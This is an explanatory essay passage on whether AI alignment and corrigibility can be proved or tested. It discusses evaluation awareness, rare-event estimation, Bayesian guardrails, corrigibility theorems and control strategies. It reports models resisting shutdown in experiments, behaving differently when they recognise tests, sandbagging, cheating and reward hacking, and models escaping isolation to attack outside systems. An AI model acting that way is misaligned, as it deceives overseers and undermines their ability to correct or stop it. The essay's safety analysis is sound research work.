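In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no amount of testing can show that a language model is aligned. He compares two rules a model might have learned: to tell people the truth, or to tell people the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Everything the model did before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. Nobody has tested a language model that had power over humanity, and nobody could do so safely. Arvan thinks that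 studying a model's internals doesn't help either, because researchers can observe them in only a tiny share of possible situations.

The argument adapts a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", defined as green before 2030 and blue afterwards. The riddle is why we should expect emeralds to be green in 2031 rather than blue. David Hume had already argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions. Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman's riddle raises a further problem about science, which treats some regularities as worth projecting into the future and ignores others.

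If Arvan's argument were a proof that alignment is impossible, the same reasoning would prove that we can't rely on gravity. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that our evidence about gravity also fits theories in which gravity stops working next year. The reasoning would also defeat Arvan's own remedy, which is to align AI systems as societies align people, with police, armies and social incentives. The evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the theory that deterrence works only until some future date.

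His academic paper goes further and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because there are so many more misaligned rules. But the number of misaligned rules doesn't determine their total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.5 per cent, the second 0.25 per cent, the third 0.125 per cent and so on for ever, their total probability is only 1 per cent.

A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose the security team thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its agent is honest and a 10 per cent chance that it will behave well only until it has power. Both kinds of agent would pass every test, so after a million clean tests the chances are still 90 and 10 per cent. Unlike an emerald, an AI system may also have a reason to change. If it has goals that its owners would reject, hiding them until nobody can interfere is a good strategy.

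Goodman argued that we can't reject a rule for having an arbitrary date in it just by preferring simpler explanations, because simplicity depends on the language we use. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means blue before 2030 and green afterwards. In that language, "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and then bleen". According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. For a neural network, the relevant language is whatever its architecture and training make easy to represent, and people's sense of simplicity may be a poor guide to that.

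A preference for simple rules also doesn't count against every kind of treachery. The rule "Pursue this goal, and take into account what people will do about it" is short, and it can produce good behaviour under supervision and bad behaviour without it, even if it doesn't specify a date for the change.

Access to a system's internals weakens the argument more, because it can make a proof possible, and a proof isn't a finite record of behaviour. The gateway proof covers every message that M might propose on any date, however powerful M has become, as long as the assumptions about G still hold. A commenter on the LessWrong question mentions Intel, which recalled a faulty processor in 1994 at a cost of $475 million. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification. Arvan's argument is stronger against current research on the internals of language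 models, since much of it observes how parts of a network respond to sample inputs and could miss a part that responds only when the system has power. But the weights are finite, and researchers can read all of them. Working out what the weights do can take more computation than is feasible, but that obstacle doesn't follow from Goodman's riddle.

A language model with fixed weights also has no clock. It can learn the date, or how much power it has, only from its input, and testers can fake that input. For example, they can tell it that the year is 2040 and that it runs the national electricity grid. How much the testers learn from its response depends on whether it believes them.

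### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or lying about their work. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often noted in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

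A year later, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could recognise tests when asked. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

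Such scores are sensitive to the choice of questions and records. A fixed set of questions could make a model's score up to 0.08 too low, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. Every model they used as a judge rated the real sessions of Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those of the other models, and they only partly corrected for this. Chats also made up 76 per cent of the test records but 56 per cent of the real ones. A model that guessed "test" for every chat would score about 0.60, so this imbalance can't explain most of the result.

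A model that can recognise tests when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, or behave differently if it does. Some models do raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs, and an Anthropic report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

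Other models rarely mention that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. From 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", they calculated a direction in each model's internal activity that separates the two situations. They used it to distinguish real users' prompts from questions in an honesty test, and the best layer in every model scored above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The models may recognise tests without mentioning it, or the signal may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary requests.

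Suppose the office agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well on those. Only 300 of the team's 3,000 tests then count, and the rule of three's bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the agent recognises every test, the tests give no bound. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do if it thought the consequences were real.

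One response is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and run the tests again. Several experiments cited by Li and colleagues found that this changes safety-relevant behaviour, which is evidence that awareness had affected the original results. The change doesn't show that the suppression was complete. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. Test awareness matters for safety cases, the structured arguments developers make for deploying a system, because they rely heavily on test results.

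### Estimating events too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, has looked for something between a proof and a sample, which its researchers call a heuristic argument. Like a proof, a heuristic argument uses information about how a system works. But it assumes that quantities are independent unless someone has found a connection between them, so it may have to change when a new connection is found.

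Suppose a payroll file can leave the office only if two filters both miss it, and tests show that each filter misses 1 file in 10,000. If the filters are independent, both miss 1 file in 100 million. Supporting that figure by direct testing would take 300 million trials without a miss. But if both filters fail on the same scanned documents, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. A proof would have to allow for this worst case until someone ruled it out, much as the proofs by Gross and colleagues had to assume that small errors all add up.

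*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a study done for ARC, tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed these models random strings, such as jumbled Python code or Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Even then, the rarest tokens were the top prediction only about four times. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these tokens as the top prediction even once.

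Two of the methods use importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose one in a billion real requests triggers a leak, but one in ten test requests does. Each leak in the tests then counts as one hundred-millionth of a leak, which brings the estimate back to one in a billion. This doesn't work if the search never finds a trigger.

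Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability of a rare token without needing to find an input that produces it. It records the model's internal state just before the output on a sample of ordinary inputs, and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the rare token.

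All the methods beat plain sampling, though one simple baseline barely did, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for triggers, because some triggers are infeasible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. No feasible search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but one can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without having an example of an input that causes it.

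In July 2026 this research still used very small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also used transformers of one, two and four layers. They found that ARC's recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest events, because the two parts are uncorrelated but not fully independent. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a one in a billion chance can be split into nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. This method was more accurate than ARC's on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method could score better because it tends to overestimate. They also criticised Wu and Hilton for scoring methods after adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the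 true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates against a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers would choose a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Such a model would be a hard case for the recombination method, because if the trigger for its bad behavior never occurs in the sample, the sample may contain no trace of how the model responds to it. The trigger could also work by making otherwise unrelated parts of the model act together, which the assumption of independence leaves out.

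### Bounding harm without knowing which theory is true

When several theories fit the evidence, another approach is to block any action that would be too dangerous if a plausible one were true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues analyse such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). It gives each theory a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, so theories that predicted the observation well become more probable and the others less so.

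Suppose the office agent wants to send a file to a new business partner, and the guardrail is considering three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is genuine and careful | 90% | 0.1% |
| The partner's account is poorly protected | 8% | 5% |
| The partner is an impostor | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.7 per cent. The guardrail instead uses the highest estimate from any sufficiently probable theory. It goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total probability of the theories up to and including it. With α at 5 per cent, it keeps the first two theories and puts the risk at 5 per cent. Lowering α to 1 per cent adds the impostor theory and raises the risk estimate to 60 per cent.

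The guarantee depends on how far the probability of the true theory can fall. Suppose that probability starts at 1 in 1,000. Misleading evidence can lower it, but the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 1 in 20. So if α is below 1 in 20,000, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the guardrail never drops the true theory. As long as the guardrail keeps that theory, it never underestimates the risk. Unlike the rule of three, this result doesn't require independent observations or unchanging conditions. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, but it holds only after enough of them, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

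But the company doesn't know how much probability the true theory started with, so it can't be sure that α is small enough. If none of the theories is true, the guarantee fails, as the hospital's certificate did when its world model left out the strike.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but also rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10 per cent risk per action,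 because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. An office agent that acts thousands of times a day would need a far lower threshold.

The guardrail also offers a partial answer to Arvan. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree as long as the system for recording harm works. In one, the data show whether harm has occurred, while in the other they show only whether someone has recorded it. No observation can separate these theories until the recording fails, which an agent might bring about by tampering. But if α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories and can refuse the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. It must then also refuse many harmless actions that are dangerous according to some theory it has kept.

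In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop AI systems that could serve as guardrails for others. The paper lists six open problems to solve before its theorems can be turned into a working system, including excessive caution and how to express harm in terms the guardrail can use. A guardrail for an office would also need vastly more theories than the game, which had at most 1,024, few enough for a computer to update one by one. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The bound would then depend on the network's accuracy, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the network's mistakes.

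## Does corrigibility need less proof than alignment?

A company that can't prove its agent will do what the owners intend might settle for an agent that lets them correct it. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. If the office agent is corrigible but has poor judgement about contracts, the staff can stop it, retrain it and restart it. The company then doesn't need to prove that the agent's judgement is good, as long as it has strong reason to believe that the agent will let the staff do this.

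Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and two colleagues made the idea more precise in *Corrigibility* (2015). Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
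4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Requirement 3 excludes an agent that wants to be shut down and behaves alarmingly to get someone to press the button. Without requirement 5, a program that did nothing would qualify. The list doesn't mention honesty, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes broader aims from the same 2015 paper, including not deceiving the programmers and repairing safety measures that break.

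The requirements are hard to combine because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on. If the company scores its agent by the number of letters it answers, a shutdown at noon lowers the score by the number it would have answered that afternoon.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when an agent would let a person switch it off. In their off-switch game, the agent can take a proposed action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it may be uncertain what they are.

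Suppose the office agent is about to send a contract. If the terms are what the owners want, sending it is worth 10 to them, and if not, it costs them 12. The person knows whether the terms are right. The expected value of each option depends on how confident the agent is:

| Agent's confidence in the terms | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 0 | 6 |
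| 99% | 9.78 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At 60 per cent confidence the agent gains a lot by waiting, because the person will stop a bad contract, but at 100 per cent it gains nothing. People also make mistakes. With these figures, an agent at 60 per cent confidence should wait if the person is wrong less than 44 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence it should wait only if the person is wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time. The agent defers because it is uncertain about what people want, so its deference can fade as it learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise notes that the result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational.

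Private information can also undermine deference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that it can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, the office agent may have read an email that settles the terms of the contract. If the manager hasn't seen the email and is likely to block the contract, the agent does better by the owners' standards if it doesn't ask.

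*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the agent in the game is already trying to maximise the person's utility. Nobody knows how to make sure of that. A company that relied on this result would need something close to a proof of alignment, because it would have to verify that its agent aims at what the owners want and that it stays uncertain enough about what that is.

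### Five objectives or a million

The hope for a smaller proof therefore rests on making deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical reason to prefer a short list of goals. In the paper's model, N agents, including people and AI systems, exchange messages until they roughly agree on M objectives. Even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

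*M × N² × log(1/ε)*

where ε is the amount of disagreement they tolerate. Twice as many objectives require twice as much communication, and twice as many agents require four times as much.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable follows only if the number of objectives, M, is astronomical, because the number of bits required grows only in proportion to M. M would be that large if every possible situation needed its own objective. For one person, one AI system and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the formula, which leaves out a constant factor, gives about 130 bits for five objectives and about 27 million bits (about 3 megabytes) for a million. A person answering one yes-or-no question per second could supply the 27 million bits in ten months without a break.

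Nayebi identifies another barrier, which remains even if the agent has only one objective. If an agent can face a vast number of situations and its developers can sample only some of them, they will miss rare situations in which its reward is badly wrong. Nayebi argues that reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way nobody wanted, is therefore inevitable in some situations. This matters for corrigibility because a serious attempt to shut down a capable agent against its interests is the kind of rare situation that developers might miss.

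### One reward, or five utilities

In the 2025 paper, Nayebi starts with a no-go result for agents that maximise a single reward, added up over time. The environments in the proof have three special features:

- A shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 for ever.
- A tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Catastrophic states to which the reward function wrongly gives a positive score.

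The agent resists shutdown whenever it expects a positive total reward from continuing to run, and it tampers with its reward whenever it can. If an environment also contains a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, the best plan includes the catastrophe. So no single reward function meets all five of Soares's requirements in every such environment.

Nayebi's alternative is an agent with five separate utilities, ranked by weight. Suppose the designers choose these weights:

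| Utility | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 10 | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 8 | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 5 | 0 if the agent's choice leaves other options open, otherwise down to −1 |
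| The task | 1 | Between −1 and +1 |

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, which normally means that no gain in a lower-priority utility can make up for any loss in a higher-priority one. But the agent in the paper maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its utilities. It avoids the no-go result because its utilities reward deference directly and the game has no tampering action. If the agent could replace its total score with a large enough constant, the argument about tampering would apply to it too.

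The ranking holds because the gaps between the weights are large enough. Suppose that any harmful side effect costs at least 0.5 on the low-impact scale. Then:

- Acting without approval loses 20 points for deference. The agent could gain at most 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, so it ends up at least 1 point worse off.
- Lying loses 12 points and gains at most 5 + 2, so it costs at least 5.
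- A side effect loses at least 2.5 points and gains at most 2, so it costs at least 0.5.

An agent that gets the highest possible total does none of these things. If its average total falls short by at most ε, then it can act without approval with probability at most ε/1, lie with probability at most ε/5, and cause a side effect with probability at most ε/0.5. The chance of any failure is therefore at most

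*(1 + 0.2 + 2) × ε = 3.2 × ε*

Nayebi's formula gives the same constant, 3.2, for these weights. If the total error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 per cent.

That bound is for one decision, so for an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, it allows up to 320 failures a day. For the bound to be one in a billion, the total error would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because any errors in the utilities would grow by the same factor.

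### What the theorem assumes

Nayebi's total error is the agent's shortfall from the best possible score plus four times the largest error in the score it has learned. For example, a shortfall of 0.002 and a largest error of 0.002 give a total of 0.01. The weighted score can run from −30 to 17, so in this example the learned score would have to be accurate to about one part in 23,000.

It would have to be that accurate in every possible history. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A score that is off by 20 points in one history out of a million, and perfect otherwise, has a mean-squared error of only 0.0004. A capable agent might find that history and steer towards it. To rule this out, the company would have to check a trained network on all its inputs, which is what makes ordinary verification so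 hard.

The condition on behaviour is even more demanding. Nayebi measures the shortfall against the true utilities, not the learned ones. So the theorem assumes that the agent already scores nearly perfectly on a scale that consists mostly of deference and honesty, and concludes that it rarely disobeys or lies. As stated, this condition implies the conclusion without the limit on the learned score. The theorem is useful for choosing weights, but it doesn't show that training a network on these five utilities produces an agent that maximises them, which is what a developer would most like to know.

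Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five utilities well. For language models, Nayebi suggests measurements such as the probability that a model stops when told to and its accuracy on factual questions. A model could do well on both and still mislead its owners about a contract. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact utility to prevent this. That works only if the designers have thought of a way to measure the harm.

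The agent must also ask for approval before everything it does. If the office manager gets 10,000 requests a day, she will soon approve them automatically. Nayebi proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result in that case. In the paper's example, carrying out the task does 2 units of harm, shutting down does 1, and the overseer always approves, so a perfectly corrigible agent always takes the more harmful option. Nayebi can show that the agent does more good than harm only by assuming that the overseer refuses whenever refusing looks better given the available information.

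### The trouble with caring about tomorrow

Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that make many decisions in a row. Such an agent counts a point in the next round as worth γ points now, a point in the round after that as γ², and so on. If γ is close to 1, the agent might break a rule now to secure many points later, for instance by preventing a shutdown. The proof rules this out by requiring that everything the agent could gain in later rounds be worth less than the smallest penalty for a violation now.

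With the weights above, γ must be below 1/121, so the agent has to count tomorrow's points at less than 1 per cent of today's. According to Nayebi, increasing the weight on low impact can raise the limit to as much as 1/3. But the ranking then forces the three weights above it to rise too, which increases the future rewards that the penalty has to outweigh. Once we include these increases, the limit is always below 1/10. Nayebi also suggests clipping rewards, but clipping every round in the same way shrinks the penalties too, and the condition still fails for any γ of 1/2 or more.

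The failure bound also grows rapidly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.005 and the total error is 0.01, the bound is 6.7 per cent for one round and more than 1,300 per cent for two, so it is uninformative after the first round. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that gives weight to the future, as an office agent must when it plans a week's work.

To meet the requirement about successors, Nayebi assumes that every agent the office agent builds inherits exactly the same five utilities. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the old agent doesn't have to judge the new one's reasoning. But somebody still has to enforce the inheritance, and if both agents are trained networks, copying a list of utilities doesn't guarantee that the new agent will maximise them.

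### Checking an agent after an attack

Attackers could modify a corrigible agent, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the modified agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. The proof uses the same argument as Rice's theorem, with a forbidden action in place of the mailed payroll, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular agent. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents that are easy to verify. But a company that suspects an attack can compare the agent's code and weights with a protected copy and restore the original if they differ, without working out what the modified version would do.

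As a practical substitute, Nayebi proposes checking the agent over a limited number of steps. The verifier simulates the agent in its environment many times, records whether it breaks a rule within those steps, and adds random noise to the results to protect private data. It approves the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4.

But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of a violation within the limit. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run in ten would usually pass this check. A lower threshold would help, though no number of simulations can distinguish a zero chance from a very small one. The security team would learn more by applying the rule of three to a long series of runs without a violation. Either way, the result covers only the simulated environment, and an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently outside it.

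### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. This requires neither uncertainty about human wishes nor a large reward for obedience. The proposal responds to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed.

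Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. A customer who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit. Thornley's agent would have no preference between a short day and a long one, even if it could answer an extra letter on the long day. Yet it would prefer a long day with the extra letter to a long day without it. Its preferences are incomplete, because the options don't all fit on a single scale from worse to better.

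Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the staff will shut the office agent down at noon. It answers 10 letters by noon and 30 by the evening, so it expects to answer 20. If it spent some time persuading the staff to leave it on, it would answer one letter fewer, but its chance of running until evening would rise to 90 per cent, so it would expect to answer 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27. An agent that maximises the expected number of letters will persuade them. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. If it persuaded the staff, it would answer 9 letters instead of 10 when shut down at noon, and 29 instead of 30 when left on until evening, so it leaves them alone. Thornley proves that preferences of this kind, together with some other conditions, lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

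The proposal also has experimental support. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train such agents and first tested it in very simple settings. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied it to neural networks that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown. Each network plays the same game repeatedly, and coins are worth less if it keeps choosing the same length of game, so it learns to vary the length at random while still collecting as many coins as it can in the time available. On new grids, these networks collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary ones did, by 11 or 18 per cent depending on the training algorithm.

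The LessWrong version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned the pattern too. Qwen chose the longer option 99.5 per cent of the time before training and 48.7 per cent afterwards. In a harder test, the models could accept a loss to make an early shutdown less likely. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. This is encouraging because the models hadn't trained on such choices, but a 23 per cent chance of interfering with shutdown is far from a guarantee. In an earlier experiment, another small model influenced its human overseer 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent afterwards.

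So Thornley's approach leaves much the same gap as Nayebi's, because the theorem applies to an agent with certain preferences and a network may not have them. One practical advantage is that a developer can easily observe how long an agent ran, so training can reward the right behaviour accurately, whereas rewarding good values requires someone to recognise them. Thornley hypothesises that this makes the pattern easier to instil reliably than alignment, but the researchers have yet to test this.

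The approach also has drawbacks. Thorstad points out that staying on longer is often the right thing for an agent to do. If the office agent were trained this way, it might decide at random whether to renew its own software licence, even if renewing it would double its useful work. The loss has no upper limit, because the agent ignores how much more it could achieve with the extra time. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

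The preferences also don't guarantee that the agent will build only agents that accept shutdown. A reply posted with the LessWrong version concedes this but argues that exact copies would share the original's preferences, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building.

### What the company would still have to verify

If no full proof of corrigibility is available, the company can divide the problem. It can verify the switch itself by ordinary engineering, at least if the switch works from outside the agent and doesn't need its cooperation. Harder questions remain about the agent's behaviour:

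- Does it leave the switch alone when it has a lot to gain from staying on?
- Does it give the staff the information they need to decide whether to use the switch?
- Does it accept changes to its goals, as well as shutdown?
- Do its later versions, and any agents it builds, behave the same way?

This list is much shorter than a complete account of what the owners want, and none of it requires the staff to know what a good contract looks like. In that sense corrigibility needs less proof than alignment. But the company would need more confidence in each answer, because it relies on corrigibility to repair everything else.

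If the agent makes mistakes in ten letters a day, clients complain, the staff retrain it, and the damage is limited to the letters it sent before then. A tendency to resist shutdown is harder to notice because it might show only when somebody really tries to shut the agent down, perhaps once a year. The company can hold drills, and 300 successful ones would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, but only if the agent responds to a drill as it would to a real shutdown. If it successfully resists a real shutdown, the company may not get the chance to retrain it.

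Some failures of corrigibility, though, occur openly in harmless tests, so researchers can change the instructions and try again. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow it reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over any other, the figure fell to 2 per cent. Thorstad takes such results as a reason to doubt that models would still resist shutdown in a catastrophe, when people would make their request and their reasons very clear. This is plausible for a model that has misunderstood its instructions,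 but much less so for one that understands them and has other goals.

Honest reporting matters as much as obedience to shutdown requests. An agent that openly refuses one shutdown request in 100 has a serious fault, but the staff will see the refusal and can respond. An agent that obeys every request but falsifies its reports may do more damage, because the staff have no reason to shut it down.

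## What happens to strategies based on control?

A company can also plan for an agent that would resist shutdown or falsify its reports if it could. Control means limiting and supervising what the agent can do, with measures that should hold even if its aims are bad. The argument for safety then depends on what the agent can do under supervision rather than on its aims.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, between restricting what a system can do and shaping its goals. Haider argues that neither can give people complete control of a superintelligence, but defines complete control as both predicting everything the system will do and ensuring that it meets the safety requirements in every situation. The gateway G ensures that the system meets the address rule in every situation without predicting everything the system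 will do. Haider also correctly notes that no system can carry out the order "disobey this order", but a company doesn't need to give that order.

Haider advises putting effort into detecting and limiting unexpected behaviour, and accepting a small rate of error. This advice doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. The company then has to show that the rate is small. Without a proof of alignment, it needs some combination of three claims: the agent lacks certain abilities, its environment is closed, and supervision detects bad acts in time.

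### Showing that an agent can't do something

The company can prove some claims of this kind. If the agent has never had access to the payroll and can't work it out from other files, the agent can't leak it.

Claims that an agent lacks a skill are harder to prove. Suppose the company wants to rely on the agent being unable to find flaws in the company's mail server. If the agent finds one in a test, it has the skill, but if it finds none, it may lack the skill, have had poor instructions, or have held back on purpose. Nobody can yet prove from the weights of a large language model that a skill is missing, so the company has to rely on tests.

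A test puts an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails it, and models now pass most existing tests. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt every task, to establish how hard it is, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

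Evaluators also have to rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 probably wasn't holding back, and also exposed many cases of cheating. So the claim that GPT-5 lacked dangerous abilities depended partly on being able to supervise it.

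A developer can try to keep an ability out of a model. Common methods include filtering the training data and making a trained model "unlearn" something, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the developer still has to test whether the method worked.

Once a model has the ability, this part of the argument no longer holds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards in its place. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" one. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models may have a critical level of ability in cybersecurity, so it could no longer argue that its best models weren't good enough at attacking computers to do much damage.

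### Closed surroundings

Proof can help most in showing that an agent's surroundings are closed. But the proofs about the gateway and the seL4 kernel cover far less software than a company uses to train or test a large model. For the rest, developers rely on ordinary engineering and on attempts to break the software.

Control measures weren't enough in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face in July got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

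These incidents undermine the common informal argument that a model in a test environment can't hurt anyone outside it, though they don't refute any proof about a kernel. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on such isolation alone for highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a sensible test, but it only tests the enclosure against today's models, and the next model may find flaws they missed.

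An enclosed system also needs an opening to be useful. The office agent must send letters and talk to staff, so the company can't block every way it might affect the world. Haider notes Bostrom's point that even a narrow channel might be enough for an isolated superintelligence to manipulate people.

### Noticing in time

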